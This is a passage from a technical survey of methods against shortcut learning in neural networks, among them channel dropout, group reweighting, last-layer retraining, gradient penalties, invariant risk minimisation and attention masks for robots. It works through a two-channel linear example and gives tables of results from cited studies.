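In an attention layer, each channel's contribution is aᵢ(u·vᵢ). If dropout zeroes whole contributions and the attention weights stay fixed, the same derivation gives the penalty [p/(1 − p)] Σᵢ E[(aᵢ u·vᵢ)²]. Halving a channel's attention weight and doubling its value vector leaves this penalty unchanged, so the rescaling that defeats an attention dispersion penalty does not reduce this one. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the contributions are equal, so channel dropout is in this sense a dispersion penalty on contributions.

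For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues derive an approximate penalty,

½ [p/(1 − p)] Σ q(1 − q) Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

where the outer sum runs over training examples and q is the model's predicted probability for one class. The penalty is small for a feature that is usually zero, provided that the model is confident when the feature is present. Dropout therefore tolerates large coefficients on rare, informative features. In a simulation with 50 such features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones, dropout reached an accuracy of 0.73 on examples that contained a useful feature, against 0.66 for an ordinary penalty on squared coefficients.

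That is an advantage in document classification, but an identity word in hate-speech data can also be absent from most posts and may lead to a confident prediction when it appears. The penalty does not depend on the labels, so it treats a shortcut and a core feature alike if they have the same statistics. The approximation also tends to underestimate the true penalty when predictions are very confident, so the tolerance for such features may be smaller than the formula suggests.

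### The two-channel example with dropout

In the two-channel example, both inputs have variance 1. Write w₁ for the shortcut's coefficient, w₂ for the core channel's, and k for p/(1 − p). The best fit under dropout satisfies

(1 + k)w₁ + 0.63w₂ = 0.9
0.63w₁ + (1 + k)w₂ = 0.7

At a rate of one half, k = 1 and the coefficients are about 0.38 and 0.23. The table shows other rates. The errors are for a model that receives both channels.

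| Dropout rate | Shortcut coefficient | Core coefficient | Ratio | Squared error, training data | Squared error, shortcut swapped | Accuracy, shortcut swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 2.48 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 1.91 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 5% |

The difference w₁ − w₂ is proportional to 0.2(1 + k) + 0.126, which is positive at every dropout rate. The ratio w₁/w₂ never falls below 9/7, the ratio of the two channels' correlations with the label. The model therefore follows the shortcut whenever the channels disagree, and accuracy in deployment stays at 5%. Squared error under a swap still falls, because the model's outputs become smaller and its mistakes less confident.

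### Copies of a channel

Suppose two channels are exact copies and each has correlation ρ with the label. An ordinary least-squares fit determines only the sum of their coefficients, so one copy may carry all of it. Dropout also penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, which for a given sum is smallest when the coefficients are equal, so each copy gets ρ/(2 + k). If the channels are redundant sensors and one fails, the other still supplies half of the signal, as the system's designer would want.

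Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, reach a similar conclusion for a one-layer network with sigmoid outputs. Their approximate training loss is the ordinary loss, scaled down, minus products of contributions from different channels. When two channels are positively correlated, the extra term favours coefficients of the same sign, which they call soft ties. For squared error the two accounts agree exactly. Without rescaling and without the constant b, the expected loss on one example is

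(1 − p)(y − f)² + py² − p(1 − p) Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ

and after rescaling the coefficients this is the ridge penalty again.

Copies of a shortcut protect each other in the same way. If the example has n copies of the shortcut and one core channel, and dropout removes each independently at a rate of one half, the shortcut's total coefficient exceeds the core channel's by these ratios:

| Copies of the shortcut | Total shortcut coefficient | Core coefficient | Ratio |
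|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 6.4 |

With three copies of the shortcut, the ratio is already higher than the 3.5 of a fit without dropout. The core channel has no copy, so it takes the full penalty, while the shortcut spreads its coefficient over several channels and is penalized less. Dropout removes all three copies together in only one of every eight training examples.

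Dropping the copies as a group brings the ratio back to 1.6. A developer can do this when the copies have an obvious common source, such as three axes of one accelerometer or all the images from one camera. It is much harder when a background covers half of an image's patches, because the developer first has to know which patches belong together.

### A missing channel and a misleading one

The linear model has to use the same coefficients for every mask. A neural network can be more flexible, which weakens the effect of dropout when all the channels are present.

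The expected loss under dropout is a sum over masks of the loss on the remaining channels, weighted by each mask's probability. If the network can detect which channels are missing, it can in principle minimise each term separately. With all channels present, the loss is the ordinary training loss, so the best solution for that term is the one the network would have learned without dropout.

In the two-channel example, such a network follows the shortcut whenever it is present and the core channel otherwise. Its accuracy is 85% when the shortcut is removed, the best the core channel allows, but still 5% when the shortcut is swapped. A removal test would therefore make the network look robust, and only the swap would show that it relies on the shortcut.

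Dropout helps with a misleading channel if somebody can detect the fault. An operator who notices that a sensor has frozen can blank it, and a network trained with dropout will handle the missing input. In the example, that raises accuracy from 5% to 85%. But if a shortcut's relation to the label changes without anyone noticing, nobody knows to blank that channel.

### Deleting the most useful features

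Random masks seldom remove exactly the features that matter most. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) instead trained linear classifiers against the worst-case removal of features. They argued that penalties which spread weight evenly over features are too generic to provide the robustness a particular task needs.

Their method assumes that an adversary may set up to K features to zero in each training example. With labels of plus or minus one, feature i contributes y·wᵢxᵢ towards the right answer, so the adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the classifier minimises

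½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

where the sum runs over training examples and C sets the balance between the two terms. The problem is convex, and a standard quadratic programming solver can find the optimum. It is practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

In the two-channel example with K = 1, this method gives the two channels equal coefficients, which random dropout cannot do. When both channels are right, the adversary deletes the larger contribution and leaves the smaller one. Making one coefficient larger than the other therefore gains nothing, and the optimum makes them equal. The channels then tie whenever they disagree, and breaking ties by coin toss gives an accuracy of 90% in training and 45% in deployment, the same as equal attention with capped values. But the protection depends on K. If there are two copies of the shortcut and K is still 1, one copy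 always remains, and the best classifier, ignoring the penalty on the squared coefficients, gives the core channel a coefficient of zero.

Globerson and Roweis first tested the method on artificial data in which one of 20 features was much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test examples, the error rate of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, rose, while their classifier's stayed roughly constant. They also trained on 50 images per class to separate pairs of handwritten digits. Their classifier again lost less accuracy when they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. On one set of emails, it filtered spam better even when no words were missing.

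They chose K on held-out data with the same amount of deletion as the test data, so both methods were tuned with some knowledge of the deletion at test time. For one pair of digits with 50 randomly deleted pixels, the best K was about 25. A larger K prepares the classifier for damage that random deletion rarely causes.

### Tests with missing channels

The clearest evidence that whole channels have to be dropped comes from Neverova and colleagues' gesture recogniser. Its input channels are video of each hand, a skeleton from motion capture, and audio. They trained a separate path for each channel, then joined the paths and dropped each channel with a probability of 10%. The comparison network had the same pretraining but used 20% ordinary dropout on individual inputs. The table gives accuracy on short blocks of video.

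| Missing channel | Ordinary dropout | With channel dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.77% | 96.81% |
| Left hand | 89.09% | 91.87% |
| Right hand | 81.25% | 85.36% |
| Both hands | 53.13% | 73.28% |
| Motion capture | 38.41% | 92.82% |
| Audio | 84.10% | 92.59% |

Without motion capture, the ordinary network was wrong more often than right. The other channels contained enough information for almost 93% accuracy, but the network had not learned to use them alone. Channel dropout corrected this without reducing accuracy on complete inputs.

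Channel dropout protected less well when both hands were missing. Independent masks with a rate of 10% per channel remove both hands in only 1% of training examples, and the remaining channels may also contain less information about finger positions. A simpler test on handwritten digits, with each quarter of the image as a channel, shows the same steep decline. Channel dropout reduced the error from 10.7% to 2.3% with one quarter covered, and from 68.0% to 24.9% with three covered.

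Neverova and colleagues also added noise to channels instead of removing them. The ordinary network was already fairly robust, and channel dropout added at most about one percentage point. They did not test a channel that carried a clean but misleading signal.

Independent masks leave most examples with a similar number of channels. With eight channels and a dropout rate of one half, all eight are kept in 0.4% of examples and exactly four in 27%. *Channel Vision Transformers* (Bao, Sivanandan and Karaletsos, 2023) replaced independent masks with hierarchical channel sampling, which first draws the number of channels to keep, with every number from one to eight equally likely, and then draws a random set of that size. Each count occurs in 12.5% of examples, and a given channel is absent from about 44%. In the paper's comparison, models trained with independent masks did best at the channel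 counts most common in training, and a standard vision transformer did better with hierarchical sampling at every count.

Their main test used microscope images of cells with eight channels, five fluorescent and three brightfield. The task has 160 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.6% of the time. ChannelViT, their design, makes a separate token for each channel of a patch, while a standard vision transformer (ViT) merges the channels into one token. MultiViT runs a separate transformer on each channel and combines the results at the end. The table shows average accuracy over all channel sets of each size.

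| Model | Hierarchical sampling | 8 channels | 7 channels | 4 channels | 1 channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | no | 52.06% | 5.91% | 2.38% | 3.00% |
| ViT | yes | 56.87% | 49.35% | 29.84% | 19.92% |
| ChannelViT | no | 66.22% | 41.03% | 8.56% | 2.08% |
| ChannelViT | yes | 68.09% | 61.02% | 37.37% | 20.84% |
| MultiViT | no | 49.06% | 34.10% | 12.98% | 7.97% |
| MultiViT | yes | 30.25% | 29.04% | 23.96% | 19.85% |

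Losing one of eight channels lowered the ordinary ViT's accuracy by 46 points, but lowered the accuracy of the ViT with sampling by only 7.5. Missing information therefore cannot explain most of the 46-point drop. Sampling also improved the accuracy of the ViT and ChannelViT when no channel was missing, probably by reducing overfitting.

On ordinary colour photographs, a ViT trained with sampling reached 68.9% from the red channel alone, close to the 70.0% of a model trained only on red. A ViT trained without sampling reached 29.4%. This is an easy case because the three colours are strongly correlated.

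Specialised methods do not always outperform simple ones. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) used hospital data to compare three methods designed for missing modalities with a simple baseline. None reliably beat the baseline across different rates of missing data.

### Comparisons with balancing penalties

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to train the same network with an attention dispersion penalty alone, with channel dropout alone and with both, and then remove each channel, though two studies come close.

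Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, penalised a video-clip classifier for unequal attribution between audio and video. They measured attribution by multiplying each encoded feature by the gradient of the output with respect to it, so the measure includes more than an attention weight. The penalty hardly changed mean average precision, a ranking score out of 100.

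| Training | Audio/video attribution | Mean average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74/26 | 44.82 | 42.20% |
| Balancing penalty | 50/50 | 44.89 | 42.01% |
| Modality dropout | 59/41 | 49.31 | 44.21% |

The penalty balanced attribution perfectly but did not improve predictions, whereas modality dropout clearly improved them despite achieving less balance. Unequal attribution was evidently not what limited the classifier. But Yerramilli and colleagues did not remove a modality at test time, so their results compare accuracy, not reliance. They also had not finished the run that combined the two methods.

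*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, October 2026) combined an attention entropy penalty with dropout on a two-armed robot. The robot's three modalities are camera images, motor currents and a language instruction. At each training step, the researchers added up the attention weights on each modality's tokens, and in the next step they removed the modality with the largest share from up to 60% of the examples. They applied the entropy penalty to the three shares, as suggested earlier for sensors with many time steps.

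The experiments covered six tasks, including standing up a bottle and folding a towel, with five trials each. In the vision-loss test, all camera images disappeared at a random 10% of the moments when the robot planned its next movements.

| Training | Successes, all inputs | Successes, intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout with entropy penalty | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
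| Random modality dropout, no penalty | 4 of 30 | not tested |

The combined method clearly reduced the robot's dependence on continuous vision, but the totals don't show some differences between tasks. The robot with the combined method never closed a zipper, while the ordinary robot did so in three of five trials when it had all inputs.

The experiment cannot show how much the entropy penalty contributed, because the random version changed both the choice of modality and the penalty. With a strength of 0.001 and a maximum entropy of log 3, the penalty could change the loss by at most about 0.0011. The targeted dropout was probably more important, although a small term can matter over 300,000 training steps. Attention was used both as the target of the penalty and to choose which modality to remove. The first use has all the weaknesses described earlier, but the second only requires that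 vision get the most attention.

### What channel dropout costs

Channel dropout wastes training examples when it removes a channel the network needs to predict the label. For example, if the label depends on whether two inputs differ, neither input alone helps predict it. At a dropout rate of one half, both inputs are present in only a quarter of the training examples, and the network can learn nothing useful from the rest. If the label depends on three inputs in this way, one example in eight is useful.

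No rate of channel dropout can supply information that the remaining channels lack. Bao and colleagues' ViT classified the climate zones of satellite images with 97.8% accuracy using two satellites, but with 50.6% using only the radar satellite, even after hierarchical sampling. A network that must handle every combination of channels may also do worse on a particular one. The same kind of ViT scored 45.8% on five fluorescent microscope channels when trained on all eight channels, and 55.5% when trained on only those five.

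Some architectures perform poorly when their input channels vary. Channel sampling lowered MultiViT's accuracy with all eight channels from 49% to 30%, perhaps because each of its transformers processes one channel without information about which others are present. Two convolutional networks trained unstably and ended at about 5% accuracy. In the robot study, random modality dropout performed poorly even when every input was available.

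The best dropout rate depends on how often channels will fail. In *Cascaded Multi-Modal Mixing Transformers for Alzheimer's Disease Classification with Incomplete Data* (2022), accuracy with complete data was highest without dropout. When cognitive test results were missing, a rate of 0.5 was best, and the model without dropout did much worse. A developer who tunes the rate on complete validation data may therefore choose zero, so the validation data should be missing channels as often as is expected in use. Neverova and colleagues settled on 10% per channel, while in the robot study, the rate rose gradually to 60% and returned to zero before training ended.

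Developers also have to decide what replaces a dropped channel. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists three common choices: zeros, a special mask token, and a learned vector that stands for "missing". Zeros are ambiguous because, after standardisation, zero is also the average reading of a working sensor.

In an attention layer, a zeroed channel still receives some attention. Its key is zero, so its score is zero, and the softmax gives a score of zero a positive weight. Suppose three channels have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the first is zeroed. The scores become 0, 1 and 0, and the zeroed channel receives 21% of the attention. Since its value vector is also zero, the layer's output is 21% smaller than if the code had excluded the channel from the softmax. *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data* (2022) describes a related effect in a design where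 the similarity between audio and video determines the attention weights. If either input is all zeros, every similarity is zero and the weights become constant.

Several methods avoid replacing missing inputs with plain zeros. ChannelViT leaves out the missing channel's tokens, which shortens the sequence. *Gradient-Guided Modality Decoupling for Missing-Modality Robustness* (2024) switches off the parameters that belong to the missing modality. *ShapKO* (2026), a method for medical data, uses different fixed placeholders for tests a patient never had and for tests removed only during training.

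Training with blanked channels makes the removal test more trustworthy because a blank is no longer an unusual input. The test then measures how well the network performs without the channel, with less distortion from its reaction to unusual data. But real sensors often fail by freezing, drifting or sending noise, and a network that has learned to handle a blank channel may still treat a frozen reading as correct.

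## Other ways to reduce reliance on a shortcut

Dispersion penalties and channel dropout treat every input channel alike. Most other methods against shortcuts target one feature, so the developer has to supply some information about which feature will fail. Some change the training examples or how heavily each one counts, others add a term to the loss, and others retrain part of a finished network.

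### Reweighting and worst-group training

Researchers usually divide the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. Group reweighting weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which makes the shortcut independent of the label in the weighted data. Subsampling instead discards examples from the larger groups, with the same effect.

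In the two-channel example, the shortcut is right in 95% of the training examples. Each of these examples gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each of the other 5% gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The shortcut's correlation with the label falls from 0.9 to zero, and its correlation with the core channel also falls to zero. The core channel's correlation with the label stays at 0.7, because the two channels' errors are independent. The best fit is then p = 0 and r = 0.7. The model always follows the core channel, and its accuracy is 85% whether or not the shortcut reverses.

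This lowers accuracy by ten points on data like the training set. The fit is also noisier, because a few examples have much of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. In the two-channel example it leads to the same model, with coefficients of 0 and 0.7. Every group then has a squared error of 0.51, and any change to the coefficients raises the error of at least one group.

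Both methods can fail when a deep network memorises the small groups. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained image classifiers on nine data sets with known shortcuts, most with eight images in each minority group. On seven of the nine, ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on every group of training images, but accuracy on the worst group of test images was between 1% and 42%. When the loss is near zero in every group, changing the group weights has almost no effect.

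Group DRO therefore needs strong weight decay and early stopping. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant chosen by the developer. This term is seven times as large for a group of 8 as for a group of 392, the sizes in several of Delzer and Bender's data sets.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* lists further limits: developers may have no way to obtain group labels, a handful of minority examples cannot represent a whole group, and the groups shrink when there are several shortcuts. For example, two classes and three two-valued shortcuts already produce 16 groups.

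Smaller groups also make each shortcut harder to detect within the network, according to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

### Why the training data are not enough

Reweighting works in the two-channel example only because the developer knows which channel is the shortcut. A developer who balanced the core channel by mistake would get coefficients of 0.9 for the shortcut and 0 for the core channel. Accuracy would be 95% in training and 5% in deployment, and validation data from the training source would make the mistake look like an improvement.

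No method that uses only the training data can rule this out. Suppose the training data are as before, with one channel right in 95% of examples and the other in 85%, and either channel might reverse in deployment. If the stronger channel reverses, it is right 5% of the time. If the weaker one reverses, it is right 15% of the time. Exchanging the two label values in one of these cases produces the other, so the accuracies of any decision rule in the two cases add up to 100%:

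| Decision rule | Stronger channel reverses | Weaker channel reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the stronger channel | 5% | 95% |
| Follow the weaker channel | 85% | 15% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

The training data are identical in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer one rule over another. A dispersion penalty favors even attention weights, and dropout trains the model with some channels missing, but neither indicates which channel will reverse.

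Some methods replace this information with an assumption. Just Train Twice (JTT) assumes that the first network it trains depends on a shortcut. It gives extra weight to the examples that this network got wrong, then trains again. In the two-channel example, the first network's errors are exactly the examples in which the shortcut is wrong. Multiplying their weights by 19 gives them the same total weight as the examples in which the shortcut is right, but a larger factor makes the shortcut's coefficient negative. If the stronger channel were the core feature, the same procedure would remove reliance on the core feature instead. Developers usually choose the extra weight using validation data with group labels.

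Methods that train without group labels often still use them to select the final model. When comparing methods, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected every final model by worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses group labels only for validation and weights each example by how well it matches a reference distribution. On three of four standard data sets, it reports the best worst-group accuracy among methods with the same information. It also matches or beats several methods that had group labels for all the training data. These results suggest that a small amount of group information can be enough, but not that a method can do without any.

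### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) takes an ordinary trained network and retrains only its final linear layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in the final decision.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer had sometimes helped even with unbalanced data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and accuracy on the worst group fell when they were less balanced.

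They also explained the success of Automatic Feature Reweighting, a variant that needs no group labels for retraining. It weights each held-out example by exp(−γq), where q is the probability the original network gave the correct class and γ is a constant, and adjusts for class size. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have low q, so the weights partly balance the groups. On MultiNLI, a test of inference between sentences, however, accuracy on the worst group fell as the groups approached equal size.

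In an attention network, the value vectors determine whether retraining the last layer can work. In the attention version of the two-channel example, the values are single numbers, so their weighted sum h is too. A new last layer can rescale h but cannot separate the shortcut from the core channel. If the value vectors have more than one dimension and point in different directions, the last layer can weight the channels separately.

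*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) adds an attention-based pooling layer before the final layer of a trained convolutional network and fits the pooling layer on a small balanced data set. It reports higher minority-group accuracy than DFR, Group DRO and other baselines on six data sets. Changing attention can therefore help when balanced data determine where the weight goes, which is different from spreading the weight evenly.

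### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with the shortcut changed and the label and core feature kept the same. In the two-channel example, the developer can add a copy of every training example with the shortcut flipped. The shortcut is then right in exactly half of the enlarged data, and the best fit again has coefficients of 0 and 0.7. Unlike reweighting, this works even if the shortcut is right in every original example, because the copies supply the missing groups.

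Flipping a sensor reading is easy, but changing one property of a photograph is not. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) automates the process:

1. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a training image until the biased classifier changes its answer.
2. A human expert, or a second model, decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the classifier responded to something irrelevant, and the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
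4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

The expert must supply the outside information by recognising the correct class in every edited image, but does not have to name the shortcut in advance.

### Penalties on gradients

A gradient penalty discourages the output from responding to the shortcut. If the shortcut occupies a known input channel, the penalty is the squared derivative of the output with respect to that channel. If it does not, the developer can estimate a direction v in one layer's features that separates examples with and without the shortcut. RR-ClArC, the version that Delzer and Bender tested, penalises

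λ(∇f · v)²

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to those features. The word-list method for hate-speech classifiers follows a similar idea, though it estimates each word's effect in a different way.

In the two-channel example, the penalty is λp², and the shortcut's coefficient becomes 0.459/(0.603 + λ). Once λ exceeds about 0.47, the core coefficient is larger than the shortcut's, and accuracy is 85% in both settings. The dropout calculation showed that a penalty on both squared coefficients could not do this. As with dropout, making the value vectors larger does not avoid the penalty.

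A gradient penalty can fail in a different way, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A nonlinear network's output can be flat near shortcut values of −1 and +1 but switch class between them. The penalty on the training examples is then zero, even though switching the shortcut from one value to the other still reverses the decision.

### Performance with very few minority examples

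Delzer and Bender compared four of these methods on the same biased networks. In the "symmetric" data sets below, 98% of each class has one shortcut value, and the two classes have opposite values. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the four groups, so a classifier that follows only the shortcut scores 50% on the symmetric sets.

| Data set and shortcut | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
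|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital, symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
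| Ovarian follicles, follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine data sets. It had an advantage, though, because its "expert" was a model trained on balanced data that the other methods never received. One of the two researchers appears to have led the development of CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused training images for retraining and had only 32 of them on every data set except the follicles. On the follicles, where it had 372 images, it came within about a point of CFKD.

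The scores are also uncertain because most of the validation sets had only two images from each minority group. Delzer and Bender used those images to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They also tried to label the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each decision, but got usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. Earlier studies often reported better results for Group DRO and DFR, but they used hundreds of minority examples.

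### Invariance across environments

Data from several hospitals, factories or time periods can reveal a shortcut without group labels, provided that its relation to the label varies between them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that support the same best classifier in every such environment. A common version multiplies the model's output by a factor s and adds this penalty to the loss:

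λ Σₑ (dLₑ/ds)², evaluated at s = 1

Here Lₑ is the loss in environment e. The penalty is zero when rescaling the output would not improve the fit in any environment.

Suppose the shortcut in the two-channel example is right 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while the core channel is right 85% of the time in both. The best model for the first environment has coefficients of 0.76 on the shortcut and 0.22 on the core channel, and the best model for the second has 0.37 and 0.54. With squared error, the only linear models with zero penalty are one that uses the core channel alone, with a coefficient of 0.7, and one that always outputs zero. The core-only model has the lower task loss, so a strong penalty correctly leads to that model.

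If the shortcut were right 95% of the time in both environments, the original biased fit would also have a penalty of zero, because IRM cannot detect a shortcut whose reliability does not vary between environments. Evidence for IRM's practical value is weaker than the theory suggests. Delzer and Bender describe IRM but did not test it, and they note that independent benchmarks of robustness methods have often found mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes doing as well or better.

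### SITAR and the assumption that shortcuts correlate more strongly

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) describes SITAR, a method meant to identify shortcuts from the training data alone. SITAR first compresses each input into a list of learned numbers, called latent dimensions, which should each describe a separate property. It measures the absolute correlation vⱼ between each dimension and the label, then adds random noise with standard deviation αvⱼ to that dimension during training. The classifier is trained to predict the label from the noisy version and to give similar outputs with and without the noise.

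Pal and colleagues proved that, for small α, the noise acts as a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to each dimension, in proportion to vⱼ², plus a curvature term. The penalty is therefore strongest on the dimensions that best predict the label, which they assume contain the shortcut.

The two-channel example shows what happens when the assumption holds and when it fails. If each channel is one latent dimension and the loss is squared error, the penalty is K(0.81p² + 0.49r²), where K depends on the amount of noise and the weight on consistent outputs. The coefficients are then in the ratio

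p : r = (0.459 + 0.441K) : (0.133 + 0.567K)

When K exceeds about 2.6, the core coefficient is larger and accuracy is 85% in both settings. But if the core channel is the one that is right 95% of the time, the same penalty makes the model follow the shortcut. Accuracy then falls from 95% to 85% in training, and to 15% if the shortcut reverses. Without the penalty, it would have stayed at 95%.

The main controlled test favours the assumption. It used coloured images of digits. In the usual training data, colour matched the label 90% of the time, while digit shape matched it only 75% of the time because of random label errors. When the link between colour and label was reversed in the test data, ordinary training scored 27.3% and SITAR scored 71.5%. When colour matched every training label, ordinary training and JTT both scored 0%, but SITAR scored 70.3%.

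SITAR also scored 70.2% when colour matched only 70% of the training labels, which made shape a slightly better predictor than colour. This suggests that the method can work even when the core feature as a whole predicts the label better than the shortcut does. Digit shape is spread over several latent dimensions, each weakly correlated with the label, so each receives little noise. The assumption therefore applies to individual dimensions. It is riskier for sensors, because one reliable instrument could provide most of the core information.

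SITAR also depends on having latent dimensions that separate the features. When these dimensions mixed colour and shape, accuracy on reversed colours dropped to about 10%. With equal noise on all dimensions, SITAR did not improve on ordinary training. On Waterbirds, with no minority examples in training and latent dimensions learned from pixels, accuracy on the worst group was 31.0%, against 23.9% for ordinary training. With a pretrained network and the standard training set, it reached 87.3%, close to JTT's 86.7%. On tumour images from unfamiliar hospitals, SITAR scored 83.3% against 81.6%, a gap smaller than its standard deviation across runs.

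### Spectral decoupling and gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one feature quickly, which leaves little training signal for learning another. With cross-entropy loss, the training signal from an example is σ(−m), where m is the output in favour of the correct class and σ is the sigmoid function. The signal is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the shortcut alone gives an output of 4, the signal falls to 0.018, so the network learns the core feature from that example at about 1/28 of the original rate.

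Spectral decoupling adds (λ/2)f², a penalty on the squared output, to the cross-entropy loss. The loss on each example is then lowest when σ(−m) = λm, where m is the output multiplied by the ±1 label. With λ = 0.1, m is about 1.63. Beyond that point, a network cannot keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident on examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly.

This works well if the core feature is always right. In a two-channel model with a perfect core channel, a shortcut coefficient of zero gives the ideal output for every example, so zero is the best value for any positive λ. Ordinary cross-entropy training would leave the shortcut coefficient near 1.47 while the core coefficient kept growing.

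When the core channel is right only 85% of the time, the penalty can increase reliance on the shortcut. Without the penalty, the best cross-entropy fit has coefficients of 1.47 for the shortcut and 0.87 for the core channel, a ratio of 1.7. As λ grows, the ratio approaches 3.5, the same as in the original least-squares fit. In either case, the shortcut determines the prediction whenever the two channels disagree. This agrees with Lim and colleagues' finding that penalising the size of the outputs can leave the imbalance between features in place.

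### Shortcuts spread across layers

A developer who adds a penalty to a single attention layer assumes that the layer controls a large part of the shortcut's effect. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether any one part of an image classifier has that much control in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They divided four kinds of network into six blocks and trained them on clean data and on data with a shortcut. They also trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from data with the shortcut, and compared error rates on clean test images.

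They measured two contributions to the rise in error. *Encoding* is the part that disappears when the early blocks train on clean data and the later ones on data with the shortcut. *Forgetting* is the part that remains when the early blocks train on data with the shortcut and the later ones on clean data. The table shows how much each successive block adds to these measures in DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. The first block turns patches into vectors, and the last is the final linear layer.

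| Data and measure | First block | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked images, encoding | 1.1% | 40.3% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Watermarked images, forgetting | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds, encoding | 1.2% | 19.1% | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds, forgetting | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 23.0% | 68.6% |
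| Celebrity portraits, encoding | 2.0% | 5.1% | 8.7% | 18.5% | 58.9% | 7.2% |
| Celebrity portraits, forgetting | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 10.9% | 84.7% |

No single block explained the whole effect, and networks encoded the shortcut in different places depending on the data. A penalty on a late attention layer would act on vectors that already contain the watermark, and a penalty on an early layer would miss most of the encoding in the portraits. The final layer accounts for most of the forgetting but has no attention weights to penalise.

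Much of the forgetting happens in the final layer, which helps explain why last-layer retraining can work. On the watermarked images, putting a clean final layer on top of the shortcut-trained blocks removed about 80% of the added error. The study tested only image classifiers and did not include dispersion penalties. A sensor network with one attention layer has fewer places to store a shortcut, but its encoders and classifier can still store one.

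### Directing a robot's attention with masks

In robotics, a person can often mark the parts of an image that matter, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it should lift. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used such annotations to train a small network that masks irrelevant regions. The mask serves only as a target for attention during fine-tuning. The robot always receives the full image, and it works without the mask after fine-tuning.

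The extra loss is the squared distance between the robot model's average attention and the mask, each scaled to sum to one over the image patches. If the mask were uniform, this would be the sum-of-squares dispersion penalty apart from a constant, so the two methods differ only in their target distribution. Sun and colleagues' target usually concentrates attention on a few regions, whereas a dispersion penalty would push it back towards the background.

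Tests of the method used a real robot arm on five tasks, including assembling a lamp and folding cloth, with 30 attempts per task in each condition. The changed scenes contained distractions such as spare furniture parts or an open cabinet door.

| Training | Successes, familiar scenes | Successes, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90 of 150 | 40 of 150 |
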